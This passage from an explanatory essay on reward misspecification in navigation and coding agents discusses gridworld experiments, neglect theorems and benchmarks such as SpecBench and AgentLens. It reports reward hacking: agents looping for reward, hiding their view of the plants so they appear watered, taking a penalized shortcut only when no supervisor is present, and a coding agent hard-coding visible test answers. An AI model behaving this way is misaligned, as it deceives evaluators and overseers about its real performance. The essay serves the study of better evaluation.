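Another test asks how often a car may crash before its reward function favours leaving it parked. None of the nine set a standard as strict as the estimated crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The strictest would accept a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say readers shouldn't judge by real-world standards.)

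The indoor robot's progress reward, which gives 2.5 for success and 1 per metre of progress, also fails the first test. A robot that knocks someone over halfway to a goal 10 m away, ending the episode, earns 5, while one that never moves earns 0. A collision penalty above 5 would rank the two correctly but would still permit far too much risk. The penalty would have to be about 12,500 to make staying still the better choice for any robot that hits someone more than once in 1,000 trips.

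Official measures of self-driving cars are narrow as well. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, which is how far a car travels between times when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Other measures are miles per collision and miles per death. Each covers only two of the eight items, distance and one kind of bad event. A car that learned to brake sharply because its reward omitted comfort could score very well on all three.

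Even careful designers leave these things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to commercial contracts, which are routinely incomplete because covering every possibility is impossible or too expensive. Some of the designers' wishes are also hard to turn into a reward that a learning system can use, and others become clear only once the agent is at work.

### Indifference and conflict

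Premise 3 covers two situations. Under *indifference*, good and bad paths earn the same reward, so the reward does not steer training toward either. Under *conflict*, the worse path earns more, so the reward steers training toward it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells with two scores. The agent receives the reward, while a hidden *performance function* measures what the designers want. In most of the worlds, the agent loses 1 point per step and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

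The boat race is a case of indifference. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in that direction. If it moves back and forth over one arrow, it enters the tile on every second step and earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points in an episode, which is the same amount it earns by sailing around the track, according to Leike and colleagues. The hidden score counts net progress around the track, so moving back and forth scores nothing. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to move back and forth.

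In another environment, the reward conflicts with the designers' wishes. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, but a box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a longer route leaves it somewhere the agent can move it back from. The hidden score also subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner. If the longer route takes two extra steps, it earns 2 points less reward but has a hidden score 8 points higher. The step penalty, which discourages detours in ordinary navigation, therefore favours the wrong route here. Both algorithms ignored whether the agent could move the box back.

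These results show how the fault arises but not how common it is, since Leike and colleagues deliberately made the reward and the hidden score differ. They also point out that a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it. When a failure lowers the reward itself, however, anyone looking at the reward can see that something is wrong. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) repeats these tests with language models and includes such a case. One model averaged −34 points in a world with lava to avoid, where the reward is the same as the hidden score.

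Designers partly choose how the reward and the hidden score differ. One of the 2017 gridworlds contains a flask of whisky that gives the agent 5 points and then makes most of its moves random. Leike and colleagues included those 5 points in both scores. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts them from the hidden score, so drinking the whisky in that version earns a reward that the designers don't endorse.

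### How far neglect can go

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that an agent can completely sacrifice a quality its objective omits. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. If the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

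Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos and affects four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, reached when all four values are 5. If the system starts there and is rewarded only for revenue and engagement, it will raise those two to 7.1 and reduce the others to 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

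A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, the possible states that are better than any given standard must form a bounded set (technically, a compact one). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Without the second condition, some incomplete objectives don't force the person's utility down.

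Two other assumptions limit how well the theorems apply to navigation. The first is that the robot's objective keeps rising as a mentioned attribute improves, but a success rate stops at 100%. The second is that improving an attribute uses up shared resources, but a direct route needs less time and energy than a detour. The theorems therefore don't predict that a robot rewarded only for arriving will walk 30 m. When it does, the reason is usually that its reward is the same for a shorter route. The theorems are about conflicts between mentioned and omitted attributes. They fit a robot rewarded for speed much better, since it can always save a little more time by passing closer to people.

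*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a similar result for an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. It adapts a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which employees neglect tasks that are hard to measure. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how much the agent's behaviour depends on the reward instead of on the designer's real wishes. If a measured quality is worth w to the designer and has weight r in the reward, its weight for the agent is λr + (1 − λ)w. An unmeasured quality has no weight in the reward, so its weight for the agent is only (1 − λ)w.

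Suppose there are two qualities, w and r are both 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer would like an equal split of effort. The agent spends 45% of its effort on the unmeasured quality when λ = 0.1, 20% when λ = 0.5, and 1% when λ = 0.9.

Neglect is therefore a matter of degree. An agent that first learned by imitating people may already favour sensible routes, which corresponds to a low λ. An unmeasured quality can also improve along with a measured one, since a robot that takes fewer detours runs out of time less often. Wang and Huang accept that such correlations weaken the effect but argue that the correlations rarely remove it. They have not yet run experiments to test their predictions, one of which is that giving the same model more tools will make it neglect unmeasured qualities more.

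Researchers also disagree about how serious the consequences are. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a fault in its reward, are benign. They also say it is unclear whether the scenarios of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are easy to avoid. Their own theorem predicts catastrophe from objectives that judge only outcomes, but only when the agent is extremely capable. Adding a term for path quality wouldn't by itself avoid this result, because an "outcome" in their model can be an entire trajectory.

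### What the evaluator sees

The reward, the evaluation or both can omit path quality, or both can measure it with the same formula. The table shows what an evaluator sees in each case, using SPL as the measure of path quality.

| Reward | Evaluation | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success and SPL | The 30 m robot has a success rate of 100% and an SPL of 0.33, so the detour is visible |
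| SPL | Success | A success rate of 100%, whether or not training removed the detours |
| Success | Success | A success rate of 100%, with nothing to discourage or reveal detours |
| SPL | SPL | An SPL near 1, even if the robot scrapes the wall all the way |

If the reward omits a quality but the evaluation measures it, the evaluation can expose the omission. This happened in *R²PO* (2026), which trained a language model to mark off its reasoning and its answer. The reward checked only that the markers were present, while the evaluation required each to appear exactly once. Late in training, the model began producing extra reasoning blocks. The reward did not penalize these, but the evaluation counted them as errors, so the researchers noticed the problem and traced its cause.

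When the reward includes the quality but the evaluation omits it, the designer can't tell whether the reward worked. For Xu and colleagues' delivery robots, success rate and SPL alone would not have shown the benefit of the collision penalty, or its failure if it hadn't worked. A team might then drop the penalty to simplify training, because removing it would seem to make no difference.

When both omit it, training doesn't discourage the fault and the evaluation doesn't detect it, however long either continues.

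Training and testing an agent on the same formula shows whether the agent learned what the formula rewards, but not whether the formula is right. For example, if a simulator lets robots slide around corners, SPL rewards the sliding during training and doesn't penalize it during testing.

The same problem appears in another of Leike and colleagues' worlds, where an agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. Putting a bucket over its head makes every plant look watered, and both algorithms learned to do this. A test based on the agent's own view would give it a perfect score, but the hidden performance function counts only the plants that actually have water.

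A reward and an evaluation can share a gap even if their formulas differ. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that researchers have found spurious correlations both in the models that score answers during training and in the metrics that score them afterwards. If both favour long answers, training will produce longer answers and the evaluation will record an improvement.

### Objections

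A reward given only for success may still discourage long routes, because discounting and step limits encourage speed. This is a fair objection to premise 2 as far as time is concerned. But a success rate doesn't show whether this incentive was strong enough, and an incentive for speed can conflict with safety.

For jobs where only the outcome matters, such as filing a form overnight, premise 1 is false and the success rate leaves out nothing of value. But the user may still mind if the program breaks a rule to file the form. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent completes the task through violations that a real service could not accept. An evaluator who wants to rely on success alone should first check that the success criterion rules out such cases.

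Another objection is that several measures give no clear ranking. If two agents are equally likely to lead on each of four independent measures, one of them leads on all four only one time in eight. Otherwise, the winner depends on how the measures are weighted. But a single score also depends on weights, and building them into a formula, as SPL does, doesn't make them less arbitrary. One practical solution is to set a minimum standard for each measure, then rank the agents that meet all of them by the measure that matters most for the job.

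Adding measures to the evaluation may also fail if teams start choosing agents by them. Knox and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. This is partly a statistical problem. In the earlier example, the expected SPL was 0.45, with a standard error of 0.045 over 100 episodes. If a team tests 20 equally good policies this way and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 0.53 on average, purely by luck. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes would correct this. It wouldn't help if the policy scored well by exploiting a gap in the formula, because the policy would exploit the same gap in the new episodes.

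### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to list the properties the user wants before writing the reward, so that the designer can see which of them the reward and the evaluation both omit. Knox and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to measure results, such as energy use and collisions, without dictating methods, such as staying in the middle of the road. In one study they reviewed, simulated racing cars earned reward for staying near the centre of the track and therefore didn't learn the fastest line.

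Listing the items is easier than weighting them, because they have different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but there is no comparable price for frightening a passenger. The list will also be incomplete, for the same reasons that contracts are.

Designers can therefore revise the reward as they learn more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep improving the result if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly. In the recommendation example, suppose revenue and engagement have reached 7 while diversity and well-being have fallen to 1. A little of the shared resource now adds seven times as much utility if it goes to diversity instead of revenue, so the designer should change the reward. But the designer in the model sees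 all four values. A designer whose evaluation recorded only revenue and engagement would see no reason to change the reward.

All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well. A reward revised this way may suit only the algorithm and situations the teams watched. A measure that guides every revision is also no longer an independent check.

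For this reason, evaluators should keep some measures out of both training and model selection. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write software. Each of its 30 tasks has visible tests, which the agent can run any number of times, and hidden ones. The visible tests check the software's features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. For a database, a visible test might check that the software can join two tables, while a hidden test might check that it can join them and then group and filter the result.

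Nearly every agent got almost full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap was at most 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but up to 100 points on those that needed more than 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking. Some of the gap could be ordinary failure, though, because making features work together is harder than making each one work alone.

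They also compared ways of choosing which version of the software to develop further. With Codex, always keeping the version with the best visible score gave the largest gap of the three methods. With OpenCode, that method gave better hidden scores than a more elaborate search. Selecting on the visible tests is therefore risky, but it doesn't always give worse results.

Hidden tests have gaps too. *EvilGenie* (2025), another study of coding agents, found no blatant hack that passed all the hidden tests when the problem was clearly stated. But some test sets didn't cover everything the software should do, and some agents hacked without even passing the visible tests. *EvilGenie* suggests using hidden tests as a first filter before a more expensive review by a language model.

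Keeping a measure out of training also means that the agent can't learn from it, so a designer who cares about collisions will want to penalize them in training. The evaluation can then use a related measure, such as the agent's closest distance to a person. The test conditions should vary as well. In another of Leike and colleagues' worlds, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was away, so a test with the supervisor always present would have missed the problem.

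Evaluators should also report the measures separately, because a single overall score can't show readers which quality is poor. *Beyond Task Completion* scores language-model agents on what they achieved, what resources they used, how well they served the user and whether they followed the rules. In tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, these scores revealed different failures. Wang and Huang go further and argue that a single overall score leaves almost every quality uncontrolled, however sophisticated the judge. Their claim is too strong, because the designer's own objective in their model is a single weighted sum, and an agent trained on exactly that sum would do what the designer wants.

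Reporting the agent's total reward also helps. Knox and colleagues criticise several driving studies for leaving it out, because readers then can't tell what caused the frequent collisions. If the total is low, the training may have failed, but if it is high, the reward itself is probably at fault.

Finally, evaluators can watch or read a sample of trajectories, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to count. An automatic counter can find faults that somebody did think to count, such as collisions, without anyone reading a log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) therefore exaggerates, at least for path quality, in calling log analysis the only way to verify that an evaluation measures what it is claimed to measure.

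*AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 coding attempts that passed their tests and classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which a poor process happened to produce a correct result. It did not penalize unusual but efficient attempts, as can easily happen when reviewers compare every attempt with a standard solution.

A fault this common is easy to find, because a random sample of 20 passing attempts has about a 90% chance of including at least one that has it. If a fault affects only 1% of attempts, a sample of about 300 is needed for a 95% chance of including one. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each attempt would need 25 hours, and would have to repeat the work for every new version of the agent.
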